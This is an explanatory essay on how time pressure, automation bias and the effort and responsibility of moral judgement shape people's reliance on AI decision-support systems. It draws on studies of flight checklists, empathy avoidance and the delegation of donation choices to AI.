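# Time Pressure and the Cost of Moral Judgement in AI-Assisted Decisions

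## The problem and the terms needed to discuss it

Hospitals, ambulance services, armed forces and welfare offices increasingly use software that recommends whom to treat first, what to strike or whose benefit to stop. In many cases an employee still has to approve the recommendation, sometimes within seconds. Psychologists, engineers and philosophers have studied how useful this approval is when the employee must make a moral judgement quickly. A moral judgement here means a decision about what ought to be done when other people's lives, rights or interests are at stake.

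In an invented case, a dispatcher in an ambulance control room has two critical patients and one free ambulance. One is a woman of 70 having a heart attack, and the other is a man of 30 bleeding heavily after a fall. The ambulance is 20 seconds from a junction where it has to turn towards one of them, and no other vehicle will be free for half an hour. Whoever has to wait will very probably die. A system on the dispatcher's screen recommends sending the ambulance to the woman. It estimates her chance of survival at 60% if the ambulance goes to her, and the man's at 40% if it goes to him.

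Which patient is more likely to survive is a factual question. It may be hard to answer, but records of similar patients can show whether 60% and 40% are good estimates. Whether the chance of survival should decide who gets the ambulance is a moral question, which better records will not settle. Someone who accepts both figures can still think that the man should come first because he has more years to lose, or that the two have an equal claim and the dispatcher should toss a coin. The people who built the system answered this moral question when they made it rank patients by chance of survival, but to the dispatcher the ranking looks like a medical estimate.

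She is also under time pressure, which means having less time than the decision needs. In 20 seconds she can perhaps read the notes from the two calls or think about whether the ranking is fair, but probably not both. Her deadline comes from conditions on the road, though in other workplaces employers create time pressure by setting quotas.

### Recommending and deciding

The dispatcher's software is a decision support system, which recommends an option while a person keeps the formal power to accept or reject it. A system that acts alone would redirect the ambulance to the woman, and the dispatcher might learn of it afterwards. An intermediate system could send the ambulance to the woman unless the dispatcher objects within 20 seconds. The dispatcher could still veto this, but doing nothing would count as consent.

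Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, commonly divide automated work into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A screen that showed the 60% and the 40% without highlighting either patient would stop after the analysis. The dispatcher's system goes one stage further and picks a patient, leaving her to send the ambulance. The word "formal" in the definition is somewhat suspect, though, because a dispatcher may have the right to overrule the system but not enough time to find out whether she should.

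### Automation bias, overreliance and under-reliance

Automation bias means following a system's cue, or its silence, despite available evidence against it. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, define it for policymakers a little more loosely, as a tendency to over-rely on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. An older definition, which the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues gave in 1998, names a mental shortcut as the cause. People use the cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing", in the words that Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) quote in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*

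The bias leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, a person does the wrong thing because the system recommended it. Suppose the call notes on the dispatcher's screen show that the woman stopped breathing several minutes ago, but the system's estimate doesn't account for this. The dispatcher makes a commission error if she sends the ambulance to the woman because of the 60% estimate, whether she didn't read the note or read it and trusted the estimate anyway. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the system didn't prompt them. Jovchevski and colleagues give the example of a pilot on autopilot who lets the aircraft drift from its altitude because no alert sounds, although the altimeter reading plainly differs from the flight plan. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) report in their review of the experimental work, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that imperfect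 aids lead people to make both kinds of error.

Because the definition requires contrary information to be available, a dispatcher who had none within reach did not show automation bias by following the recommendation, even if the estimate turns out to have been wrong. Jovchevski and colleagues go further and exclude errors by operators who had an unreasonable workload or no time to verify. That restriction is sensible if the aim is to say what is wrong with the operator's conduct, but it is awkward for studying hurry, because the tighter the deadline, the fewer wrong acceptances count as bias. A dispatcher in a hurry has a line of text that takes five seconds to read available, but not a three-minute recording of the call, even though both are on the same screen.

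It is also useful to have a plainer word, overreliance, for accepting a wrong recommendation, whatever the reason. Under-reliance means rejecting a right one. The dispatcher would be under-relying on the system if its estimates were sound and she agreed that survival should decide, but she overruled it out of distrust. Jovchevski and colleagues point to work on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm err discount its advice even where it outperforms human judgement. Employers need to consider both faults, because people who ignore the system entirely never overrely on it but also reject its correct recommendations.

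Neither word describes the dispatcher's thinking. She may accept a correct recommendation without looking at the notes, and no record of outcomes will show this. To detect it, someone has to observe her checking, meaning the time and effort she spends testing a recommendation before she acts on it.

### The engine-fire simulation of 1992

Accounts of automation bias often start with an experiment in a flight simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center. Degani and Palmer (1991), in *Electronic checklists*, had twelve crews from one large airline fly a four-leg short-haul trip to compare three checklists: a paper one, an electronic one that required the crew to acknowledge every item, and a more automated one that marked completed items by itself. Mosier, Palmer and Degani (1992), in *Electronic Checklists*, then looked at what the crews did in an engine emergency.

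Mosier has described that emergency from the captain's seat. Before taxiing, the crew hears that there are birds at the end of the runway. Just after take-off, the fire handle for the left engine lights up briefly and goes out. An "ENGINE FIRE" message appears, and an electronic checklist for the left engine opens automatically, with steps that include shutting the engine down. The ordinary instruments show that the left engine falters for a few moments and recovers, while the right engine is deteriorating fast. The electronic aids show nothing about the right engine. A crew that follows the checklist will shut down its better engine and have to fly back on the worse one.

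Jovchevski and colleagues give the usual version of the result, in which 75% of pilots followed the wrong automated checklist, compared with 25% of those who had a traditional one. They add that the checklist told pilots to shut down the engine that was not on fire. According to Mosier, however, the fire warning did concern the left engine, and shutting it down was bad advice because the right engine was in a worse state.

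The famous percentages also come from very small groups. Only four crews flew with each checklist, so 75% is three crews, 25% is one, and the intermediate checklist's result is two. If four shutdowns were assigned at random among eight crews, the four crews with the automated checklist would get three or more of them in 17 of the 70 possible assignments, or about a quarter of the time. One of the three crews that shut down an engine with the automated checklist restarted it at once, and all twelve crews landed safely. An experienced pilot who sat in the cockpit throughout gave the crews with the most automated checklist the highest marks for communication and decision making. The results were a good reason to run a bigger experiment, but they are close to worthless as an estimate of how often professionals defer to a machine.

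Mosier and colleagues drew a broader conclusion than people remember. They warned that making checklist procedures more automatic discourages crews from gathering information, and they counted the old practice of working through the steps from memory as an example. On that view, a well-drilled routine can take the place of looking at the instruments, much as a screen can.

*Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA on work done with Mosier, describes a later, larger experiment in which 80 students each performed a simulated flying task with 100 events to respond to. Some had an automated aid that announced events and recommended responses; the others had only the gauges and the map. Skitka told those with the aid that it was fallible and that the other instruments were always right. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18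 for students without it. On another six events, the aid gave instructions that the instruments contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them.

Yet over all 100 events, the students with the aid did better, with about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. The comparison group matters because it shows that the aid produced errors hardly anyone made without it, but was still worth having. Seeing both effects requires counting wrong acceptances as well as correct responses.

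### The hypothesis and how to test it

Neither experiment was designed to vary how much time people had, and neither posed a moral question. In a real aircraft, lives would depend on which engine the crew shut down, but nobody in the cockpit had to decide whose life should come first. The dispatcher faces both time pressure and a hard moral choice. A simple hypothesis is that the two together push people in her position to accept suggestions without examining them. This is somewhat plausible on the surface, since hurry takes away the time for checking and a hard moral choice makes thinking for oneself less inviting. Jovchevski and colleagues report that Parasuraman and Manzey list time constraints among the factors that bear on automation bias. That is a reason to test the hypothesis, but it cannot replace the test.

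A proper test would use the dispatcher's situation. Researchers would randomly give participants either 20 seconds or several minutes to decide. They would ask some participants only which patient is more likely to survive, and others which patient should get the ambulance. The system would sometimes give a good recommendation and sometimes a bad one, and a further group would get no recommendation. The software would record whether each participant opened the call notes. If the hypothesis is right, the short deadline would reduce checking and increase acceptance of bad recommendations, and both effects would be larger for the moral question than for the factual one.

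The word "together" adds the claim in that last clause. Suppose hurry raises the rate at which people accept bad recommendations from 20% to 35% on the factual question and from 30% to 60% on the moral one. The rises are 15 and 30 percentage points, and the extra 15 points come from the combination. If both rises were 15 points, hurry and moral difficulty would each do some harm, but a hard moral choice would not make people more vulnerable to hurry. Evidence could therefore show that each does harm without showing that the combination adds any.

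People in a hurry may choose more erratically, which can look like greater deference to recommendations. Suppose participants accept 90% of good recommendations and 20% of bad ones when they have time, but decide by coin toss under a deadline and so accept 50% of each. Overreliance has more than doubled, although nobody has become more deferential. If half the recommendations are good, overall acceptance has even fallen, from 55% to 50%. An experiment therefore has to report how often people accept good recommendations as well as bad ones. It also needs the group without a recommendation, because a dispatcher who would have chosen the woman anyway has not been influenced by a recommendation to choose her.

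A further problem with the moral version is that researchers have no standard for what counts as a bad recommendation about who should get the ambulance, though they have one for survival. They can plant a factual flaw in the advice, such as the ignored line about the woman's breathing, but that tests the factual question again. They can have the system recommend the woman to half the participants and the man to the other half, and measure how far choices follow the recommendation, but people can be influenced without making a mistake. Or they can ask people for their considered view beforehand, without time pressure, and see whether they abandon it when they get the opposite recommendation under time pressure. This comes closest to testing the hypothesis, though a person may have changed their mind for a good reason.

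Several findings would count against it. People might accept and check the machine's advice as often with 20 seconds as with several minutes. Hurried people might ignore the screen and act on their first impulse, which would make under-reliance the greater danger. Moral questions might make people warier of a machine's advice, so that the two pressures have opposite effects. A null result from a small study is weak evidence, however; twelve crews were too few to rule out even a large effect. And if people in a hurry do accept more advice without checking it, that doesn't show they are wrong to. A dispatcher who knows from long experience that the system's medical estimates are nearly always better than hers may do well to accept the 60% and the 40%, and use her 20 seconds on the question the estimates don't settle.

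## Why moral judgement takes time and effort

The dispatcher's question about fairness starts with two patients and one ambulance, but she has more to consider once she asks who else the choice affects. The man may have a young child, and the woman may be the only person looking after a sick husband. The dispatcher can also ask what happens to the child next month, what the woman's family could say against a rule that favours the young, and whether she would accept that rule if the older patient were her own mother.

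*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) distinguishes two demands of moral judgement, breadth and depth. Breadth is how many people, groups and relationships someone takes into account. Depth is how far the person reasons about them, whether by tracing consequences, considering another point of view or hearing out an objection. Someone who divides a relief fund equally among a thousand families is reasoning broadly but not deeply. Spending a week working out what one owes a single friend involves deep but narrow reasoning.

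Considering more people and thinking further ahead both take time and attention, so a person who considers more people can't think as far ahead about each of them. Two people with the same values can therefore disagree because one considered more people and the other thought further ahead. A dispatcher who objects to an AI system's recommendation may share the values of the people who built it.

### What breadth and depth cost

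To put this into a formula, Kanwal and colleagues draw a moral problem as a network. Each person or group with something at stake is a point, and a line joins two points if what happens to one directly affects the other. Breadth, written b, is the number of points plus the number of lines. The two patients make two points, and one line joins them because sending the ambulance to one keeps it from the other, so b is 3. The man's child adds a point and a line, which brings b to 5. Depth, written H, is the number of steps ahead for which the decision maker works out the consequences. The cost of doing all this has to stay within a budget:

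αb + βbH^p ≤ B

B is the budget, meaning all the time, attention, memory and information the person has for the problem. α is the amount of the budget needed to take in one point or line, and β is the amount needed to follow it one step ahead. The exponent p, which is at least 1, sets how steeply the amount needed rises with depth. Looking twice as far ahead takes twice as much of the budget if p is 1, and four times as much if p is 2.

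If α, β and p are all 1, the formula becomes b + bH ≤ B, so the greatest possible depth is B/b − 1, rounded down. The table gives the results for two budgets, with p = 2 for comparison.

| Budget B | Breadth b | Greatest depth if p = 1 | Greatest depth if p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5 | 11 | 3 |
| 60 | 10 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 5 | 5 | 2 |
| 30 | 10 | 2 | 1 |

When p is 1, halving the budget more than halves the depth, because the person still needs the same amount to take in who is involved and can use only the remainder to think ahead. If time is the scarce part of the budget, a shorter deadline will mostly reduce depth, unless she also decides to leave some people out.

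Breadth can rise much faster than the number of people. Four people who all affect one another make four points and six lines, so b is 10. Ten such people make ten points and 45 lines, so b is 55, and a budget of 60 is then too small for even one step ahead.

These numbers have no units. Kanwal and colleagues don't estimate α, β or p for people, so nobody can convert the dispatcher's 20 seconds into a value of B. They also chose the formula partly because it is easy to work with. They argue that following one course of action takes work at least in proportion to breadth times depth, but a planner usually has to compare several courses of action, and their number can grow very quickly. Two options at each of ten steps make 1,024 sequences. The formula leaves out this search, so for some problems it will greatly underestimate the work required.

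### When looking further ahead reverses the choice

Kanwal and colleagues show the effects that too little depth can have, using an invented online network of two extremists, two moderates and a "connector", who is the only link between the two camps. A moderator can sanction just the extremists or the connector as well. A sanction makes a user less polarised straight away, but it also causes resentment, which fades slowly and makes the user more polarised later. Polarisation then spreads along the links.

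At each step the network gets a score, which is lower the more polarised the users are and the more they disagree with those they are linked to. Later steps count for somewhat less than earlier ones. All the totals are negative, and the one closest to zero is best. Over two steps, sanctioning all three users scores −0.088 and sanctioning only the extremists scores −0.297, so the harsher policy looks better. Over ten steps the totals are −0.715 and −0.581, so sanctioning only the extremists is better, and this remains true if the moderator looks ahead indefinitely. Sanctioning the connector quickly cuts the extremists off from the moderates, but the connector is linked to everybody, so the resentment eventually affects the whole network.

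The network has five points and six lines, a breadth of 11. With all the costs set to 1, looking two steps ahead takes 33 units and looking ten steps ahead takes 121. A moderator with a budget of 60 can look four steps ahead on the full network. If she treats the two extremists as one group and the two moderates as another, and counts only the links between groups, breadth falls to 5 and looking ten steps ahead takes 55 units. She loses nothing by this, because the best policy treats both extremists alike. But if she groups the connector with the extremists as "troublemakers", she can no longer sanction the extremists alone, so she can't reach the best policy however far ahead she looks. In this example, choosing the groups well helps more than doubling the budget.

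Kanwal and colleagues chose the strength of the resentment and the other settings themselves. Their example therefore proves that a short look ahead can mislead someone whose values and facts are all correct, but it can't be used to estimate how often this happens. That presumably depends on the work. Ignoring the tenth step may do little harm when a dispatcher is trying to keep people alive for the next half hour, but it may do a lot when an official stops someone's benefit, because the missed rent and the eviction come later.

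### Why rules are cheaper than working out consequences

Computational complexity describes how the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (Stenseke, 2023) applies this idea to moral theories and introduces it with the example of a salad bar. A customer who takes every ingredient she likes has to consider each one once, so 30 ingredients take 30 judgements. However, sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple may each be delicious but taste horrible together. A customer who wants the best combination has to compare all 1,073,741,823 combinations of the 30 ingredients, which would take about 34 years at one per second.

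Each extra ingredient doubles the work, so faster thinking helps less than one might expect. At a billion salads a second, checking every combination of 50 ingredients takes 13 days, and 60 ingredients take about 37 years. (Stenseke's text gives 37 billion years for 60, which must be a slip.) Problems that grow like this are called intractable, because an exact solution soon takes more time than anyone has.

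Moral problems can have the same structure. Suppose a hospital has to evacuate some of its 30 patients before a flood. If the staff can judge each patient separately, they make 30 judgements. But if who goes with whom matters, because one patient is another's mother and a third has the only portable ventilator, they face the same billion combinations.

A rule saves work by removing options before anyone evaluates them. Kanwal and colleagues represent this by giving a score of minus infinity to any course of action that breaks the rule. With two options at each of ten steps, a rule that forbids one option at five of the steps cuts the number of possible sequences from 1,024 to 32. They treat virtue ethics, the tradition that puts good character before calculation, as requiring even less work. Someone with well-trained habits does not look ahead, because she did the work while acquiring them.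 She can act at once, though her habits may fail in situations unlike those she learned from. Organisations can do something similar by agreeing on rules before an emergency.

Some rules save more effort than others. A dispatcher can follow "Send the ambulance to whoever called first" by checking the call times, but to follow "Do no harm" she has to predict who will suffer harm, which is much of the work the rule was supposed to save. Stenseke argues that general rules, the logic needed to reason about duties, and the meaning of moral terms all lead to intractable problems too, and concludes that a perfect moral machine is impossible. Rules can also conflict. Kanwal and colleagues point out that as a decision maker considers more people and looks further ahead, the rules may forbid every option. For example, a dispatcher who may never abandon a patient she could save has no permitted option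 when there are two such patients and one ambulance.

Complexity results of this kind describe how hard a problem is in the worst case, and usually how hard it is to find the best possible answer. People mostly settle for an answer that is good enough, and many real problems are much easier than the worst case. The dispatcher, for example, has only two places to send the ambulance, so if her decision is hard, it isn't because there are too many combinations.

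### The cost that the model leaves out

In the model of Kanwal and colleagues, her problem takes little computation, because it has a breadth of about 3 and most of what matters happens within a step or two. But she is stuck on whether the man's extra years should count in his favour, and the formula has no term for that. Kanwal and colleagues assume that there is a correct measure of moral value, which scores every state of the world, and that the decision maker already knows both this measure and how the world will respond to each action. On those assumptions, a bounded thinker goes wrong only by leaving people out, lumping them together or stopping too soon.

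Many philosophers reject the assumption about value. Some hold that certain things, such as a life and a promise, can't be measured on a common scale. Others would accept a measure of each person's welfare but deny that one person's gain makes up for another's loss, so adding up welfare doesn't show which choice is right. And people who think it wrong to kill an innocent person don't usually regard the rule against it as a shortcut for a longer calculation, because they would follow it even with unlimited time. Kanwal and colleagues say they aren't arguing for any particular values, and they call their sketches of the ethical theories caricatures, but the sketches all start from one underlying score.

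Someone who rejects the score can still use part of the model. She has to find out whom her choice affects and what will follow from it, and doing more of one means doing less of the other. But she can no longer calculate how much worse a hurried choice is than an ideal one, because that requires subtracting one score from another. The model therefore explains fairly well why large moral problems take so much time and effort, but it explains poorly why a small one can keep a person awake, which can only be understood by looking at people.

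### Response times in moral dilemmas

The largest set of timings comes from the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decide whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making* (Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2018) analysed 22,451 judgements from the site, 13 from each of 1,727 visitors in the United States. The researchers estimated from each visitor's choices how much weight that person gave to features such as age or sex, then used the weights to calculate how likely the person was to make the car swerve in each scenario. On average, visitors took longer over close calls, where this probability was near 50%, than over scenarios where it was near 0% or 100%.

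The result is unsurprising, but it is only a correlation. Nobody supervised the visitors, who could wander off in the middle of a scenario, so Kim and colleagues dropped every response that took more than 120 seconds. That was reasonable, though it would also remove anyone who thought for three minutes. Scenarios with more characters take longer to read, and they may also have the closest trade-offs. A visitor who is torn between two terrible outcomes looks the same in this analysis as one who doesn't care which happens, since both come out near 50%.

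Close calls also slow people down when the question isn't moral. In *Moral and perceptual conflict processing are implemented by distinct brain activation* (2026), researchers fitted the same type of mathematical model to moral choices and to choices about what people perceived. In this type of model, a person gathers noisy evidence until it favours one option strongly enough, and conflict between the options slows the gathering. The same version of the model fitted both kinds of choice best. In *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues (2015) warn more generally against inferring how people think from how long they take to respond, because people also take longer when options are hard to tell apart. A slow answer to the ambulance question may come from long moral reflection, or just from two options that seem about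 equally good.

How long a close call takes also depends on its details. In *Evaluating Risk and Benefit Sensitivity for Cognitive Treatments* (2025), people generally took longer over harder ethical judgements about experimental treatments. They chose a treatment faster when it was more likely to cure the patient, but the chance that it would make the patient worse had no clear effect on their speed. If response time measured moral difficulty directly, we would expect risk to affect it as well as benefit.

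### From slow to costly

Whether a slow decision is costly depends on what "cost" means. In the ambulance case, each further second of deliberation harms her patients, however the thinking feels to her. Effort is separate from this harm. A person can spend a minute on a near tie without much strain, or ten exhausting seconds on a choice that turns out to be clear. To find out whether thinking takes effort, researchers have to ask people about it or watch what they do to avoid it.

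David, Vassena and Bijleveld (2024), in *The Unpleasantness of Thinking*, pooled 170 studies in which 4,670 people rated 358 tasks on the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire about how demanding and frustrating a task was. Tasks rated as more effortful were also more unpleasant. This pattern held for many kinds of task and participant, including health care and military employees. Of 15 characteristics that might have changed the pattern, only one made a significant difference: effort felt somewhat less unpleasant in studies from Asia. David and colleagues conclude that mental effort is inherently aversive.

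Grund, Roelle and Schmid (2026) argue in *Is thinking inherently unpleasant?* that this conclusion goes further than the questionnaire allows. They accept that the association is strong, with a coefficient of 0.85, but argue that the item about effort measures how difficult a task was rather than how intensely people were thinking. Unsurprisingly, people find difficult tasks frustrating. They add that the pooled studies may not have included thinking that people choose to do, which should be enjoyable according to theories of motivation. This seems right to me for chess players and philosophers, but it applies less to the dispatcher, who didn't choose her dilemma.

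If moral judgement needs mental effort, tired people should judge differently from rested ones, and they did in the two experiments of *Moral fatigue* (2019). After a tiring mental task, participants were less inclined to permit a harmful act with a good result, such as killing one person to save five, when the question focused on the killing. When it focused on saving the five, fatigue made no such difference in the first experiment (196 participants). In the second (187 participants), fatigue also changed judgements of good actions, such as jumping onto railway tracks to rescue someone. So fatigue can change a moral verdict, and the wording of the question can affect whether it does. But a changed verdict doesn't show how much thinking went into it, because the tired participants may have thought just as long and noticed different things.

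### From costly to avoided

People avoid mental effort even when nothing is at stake. In *Decision Making and the Avoidance of Cognitive Demand*, Kool, McGuire and colleagues (2010) had 43 people choose 500 times between two decks of cards. Each card showed a number, and participants had to judge either whether it was even or whether it was less than five, depending on its colour. One deck switched between the two tasks far more often than the other. Participants chose the easier deck 68% of the time. They believed they would stay for an hour whatever they did, so a wish to leave early doesn't explain their preference. Avoiding mistakes doesn't fully explain it either, because 14 of them made errors at a higher rate on the easier deck and still chose it 80% of the time. Even the 12 who had noticed no difference between the decks preferred the easier one.

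In *Empathy Is Hard Work*, Cameron, Hutcherson and colleagues (2019) used a task a little closer to moral judgement than telling odd numbers from even ones. They tested whether people avoid sharing other people's feelings. In 11 studies with 1,204 participants, people chose repeatedly between two decks. In the basic version, both decks led to a photograph of a stranger, in some studies a refugee child. After choosing one deck, participants had to try to feel what the person felt and describe it. After choosing the other, they described the person's outward appearance. On average, they chose the empathy deck 35.5% of the time.

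Cameron and colleagues tested several explanations other than effort for why people avoided empathy. Participants avoided sharing the feelings of smiling people about as often as those of angry or sad ones, so they weren't merely protecting themselves from distress. In one study, both decks asked for three words about the person's emotion, which made the writing equally hard, and people still chose empathy only 41% of the time. In another, both decks asked for empathy, one for three seconds and the other for ten, and participants chose the ten-second deck 38% of the time.

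The link to effort is weaker than the title suggests. People who rated empathy as more effortful did choose it less, but the correlation was −0.23, so the ratings account for about 5% of the differences between people in how often they chose it. How good people felt they were at empathy predicted their choices better, with a correlation of 0.39. In two of the studies, Cameron and colleagues told some participants that they were better than 95% of people at empathy and only average at the other task. These participants no longer showed the avoidance, choosing empathy 48% and 51% of the time, compared with 22% and 33% for participants told the reverse. The feedback also made empathy seem less effortful. But people may prefer tasks they believe they do well, and these experiments can't separate that preference from a dislike of effort.

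Two later studies of people with brain damage found no link between effort and choice. In *Empathy motivation is preserved following amygdala damage* (2026), the healthy comparison group rated empathy as clearly more effortful, but those ratings didn't predict who chose it. That group had only 24 members, too few to rule out a correlation as weak as −0.23. *Is damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex associated with impaired empathy?* (2026) found no significant correlation between effort and choice, either for sharing feelings or for understanding them. For sharing feelings, the correlation was 0.17, and the range of values compatible with the data just excludes −0.23. I think this is a reason to doubt that felt effort explains much of the avoidance, but not that the avoidance exists.

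Feeling what a stranger feels also differs from deciding what ought to happen to them. Participants in the card studies didn't have to help the refugee children or choose between them, and Cameron and colleagues deliberately removed any expectation of helping. They suggest that empathy without consequences may lack the rewards that would make the effort worthwhile. In one of their supplementary studies, participants read short descriptions of good and bad events instead of looking at photographs, and they chose empathy more often than not. They also felt better at it. A dispatcher reading call notes may be closer to that situation than to the one with photographs. She may still want to avoid the decision because she doesn't want to answer for a death, but that is a different motive from saving effort.

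High stakes should make the dispatcher more willing to think. Kool and colleagues found that incentives affect how much people avoid mental work, and David and colleagues review a theory of when people make an effort. On this theory, effort rises with the difficulty of a task as long as success seems possible and worth the trouble. In one experiment they describe, the cardiovascular signs of effort rose as a mental task went from easy to hard, then fell when the task became impossible. These studies did not test moral questions, but if the theory applies to them, the dispatcher should make an effort because a life is surely worth the trouble. The theory also predicts that she will stop trying if she decides that 20 seconds is too little time to make progress.

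## The burden of responsibility and the wish to hand it over

The dispatcher could decide with almost no mental effort by tossing a coin. One patient would still die because of where she sent the ambulance, and she might have to explain this to the family. Besides mental effort, moral judgement therefore carries the burden of being the person who decided. She may feel guilty for having done wrong or regret not choosing differently, and others may blame her.

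The effort of making a moral decision and the responsibility for it call for different remedies. Someone who wants to save effort can use any shortcut, such as flipping a coin, but someone who wants to escape responsibility needs another person or a machine that can plausibly be said to have made the choice, and may even do extra work to find one. Experiments that let people hand over a decision entirely give some idea of how common the wish to escape responsibility is.

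### A choice between two donations

*Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) reports two experiments with 5,639 participants, most of whom had a choice between two real donations. One was $5 to the Against Malaria Foundation for a mosquito net to protect one child, and the other was $7 to Helen Keller International for vitamin A for seven children. The malaria donation would go ahead unless the participant switched. Both malaria and vitamin A deficiency kill young children, and GiveWell, which evaluates charities, ranks both programmes among the best. The choice didn't affect participants' own pay, and the researchers carried it out for about one participant in ten.

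Before choosing, participants could delegate the decision, some to an AI and others to another participant, whose own choice would then count. Those who delegated would not learn which charity got the money. Hüholt and Szech said nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was. (It was a neural network trained on the choices of participants who had decided for themselves.)

In the first experiment, with 800 people, mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated to the AI and 6.75% to another person. Half the participants were given a harsher version of the task, in which they chose which of two donation vouchers to destroy, but this made no significant difference. In the second experiment, with larger samples from Germany and the United States, 27.8% delegated to the AI and 18.3% to a person.

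People might avoid a human delegate because they don't want to burden a stranger. Hüholt and Szech tested this with a further 592 people by telling some of them that the stranger had already chosen and would have nothing more to do. Of those told this, 11.6% delegated, compared with 11.0% of those who could delegate to a stranger but weren't told this, and 18.6% of those who could delegate to the AI. So the preference for the AI over a stranger is fairly robust, though most people in every version made the decision themselves.

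### Real and imagined consequences

If people delegate to escape responsibility, they should do it more when something is at stake. The second experiment tested this by having some participants only imagine the choice.

| Delegate | Delegated a real choice | Delegated an imagined choice |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 29.7% | 25.9% |
| Another person | 15.9% | 20.7% |

Hüholt and Szech had predicted more delegation overall when the donation was real. They didn't find this, because delegation to the AI rose but delegation to the human unexpectedly fell. Based on the percentages in the table, people were about 13% less likely to delegate an imagined choice to the AI than a real one. Hüholt and Szech report 40%, but that figure comes from comparing the change for the AI with the opposite change for the human.

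The real and imagined choices differed in more than their stakes. Participants with a real choice read that they would have 20 seconds to decide if they kept it, and a countdown ran on the screen that showed the two charities. Those who delegated never saw that screen. Participants with an imagined choice had no countdown and never had to pick a charity, even if they said they would decide for themselves. Delegating a real choice therefore let people avoid some time pressure and thought as well as responsibility. This may explain part of the rise in delegation to the AI, although the same countdown did not lead more people to delegate to the human. It can't explain why the AI was more popular than the human, because the countdown was the same for both.

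Participants who found the decision harder were more likely to delegate it. In the second experiment, 41.0% of those who called it very difficult delegated, compared with 16.8% of those who called it very easy. This fits both a wish to save effort and a wish to escape responsibility. The participants' ratings of their own responsibility are more direct evidence of the second. On a five-point scale, people who delegated to a person rated their responsibility about 0.76 points lower than people who decided themselves, and those who delegated to the AI rated it a further 0.24 points lower. But Hüholt and Szech can't tell whether delegating relieved these people or whether they felt less responsible to begin with.

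### Believing that the machine is good at this

In the first experiment, 30 of the 68 people who delegated to the AI wrote that it would make a better decision. Only 1 of the 27 who delegated to a person gave that reason, while 12 wrote that they wanted to hand over responsibility. Neither group had any information about how well its delegate would choose. Hüholt and Szech suggest that an AI makes a better excuse than a stranger because its abilities are unclear enough for people to believe what suits them.

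Hüholt and Szech asked everyone in the second experiment to rate statements such as "AI can make good moral decisions" from 1 to 5. Among participants who could delegate to the AI, the average rating was 2.81 when the choice was real and 2.63 when it was imagined. Among those who could delegate only to a person, it was 2.47 in both cases. Because the researchers assigned people to the groups at random, the groups should have started with similar opinions of AI. Having the option of handing a real decision to an AI seems to have made people think better of its moral ability.

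There is less evidence that the belief is self-serving, though it looks that way. The difference between real and imagined choices is only 0.18 points, and it may arise because people with a real choice thought more concretely about what an AI could do with it. People who delegated to the AI rated it at about 3.5, compared with 2.4 among those who could have delegated but kept the decision. They may have delegated because they had a higher opinion of the AI, but everyone gave their ratings after deciding, so they may have rated it higher to justify delegating. Those who delegated were also more likely to mention handing over responsibility when the choice was imagined than when it was real. Hüholt and Szech think people admit to this motive more readily when nothing is at stake. That may be right, but the same pattern would appear if responsibility had little to do with the extra delegation.

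### Why people who object to moral machines might still use them

*People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (Bigman and Gray, 2018) seems to conflict with these results. In most of its studies, people read about a life-changing decision and rated from 1 to 5 how acceptable it was for a machine or a human to make it. For parole, a computer scored 1.80 and a panel of experts and community representatives 3.42. For a missile strike that missed a terrorist and killed four children, a computer scored 1.69 and an officer 2.97. Participants preferred the human even when the decision turned out well. When the chosen operation saved a child from paralysis, a computer scored 2.71 and a doctor 3.43 for making the same choice. Participants saw the machines as less able to think and almost unable to feel, and these perceptions statistically accounted for much of the aversion.

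Both findings can hold because the participants had different roles. Bigman and Gray's participants were observers, who had nothing to gain from letting a machine decide. Hüholt and Szech's participants had to decide themselves unless they delegated, so delegating offered them relief. People can sincerely think that humans should make such decisions and still prefer not to make one themselves. Hüholt and Szech point to a similar split over driverless cars, where people approve of cars that would sacrifice their passengers to save others but would rather not ride in one.

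However, the studies differ in more than the participants' role. Bigman and Gray compared the machine with a doctor, an officer or a panel, whereas Hüholt and Szech compared it with a random stranger. Neither team assigned some people to observe and others to make the same choice. About 72% of the people who could delegate to the AI in the larger experiment declined, so many of them may have shared the aversion. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl, 2022) describes contrary evidence from an earlier experiment by Gogoll and Uhl, in which people who had to decide were themselves reluctant to give a machine a task that affected someone else's pay.

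Observers much prefer a machine that advises to one that decides. When Bigman and Gray asked 100 people who should decide about the child's operation, 4 chose the computer, 32 the doctor alone and 64 the doctor with advice from the computer. The dispatcher's arrangement likewise keeps a human in charge, as observers want, but it also lets that person blame the computer's advice for the decision.

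### Delegating selfish choices

People had no money to gain by delegating in the donation experiments, but they did in *Strategic Delegation of Moral Decisions to AI* (Tontrup and Sprigman, 2025). Each participant divided $10 between themselves and a recipient, and could involve ChatGPT, which then carried out the transfer by giving the recipient a payment code. About 35% involved it, although this made the experiment take much longer, and they gave away significantly less money than those who didn't. Participants classed as prosocial were more likely to involve ChatGPT. Tontrup and Sprigman argue that this is because they had more guilt to avoid.

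Involving ChatGPT took extra time, so a wish to finish quickly can't explain why people used it. Some people will apparently take longer in order to feel less responsible. The dispatcher doesn't face that trade-off, because accepting the system's recommendation is both her quickest option and the one she can most easily blame on something else.

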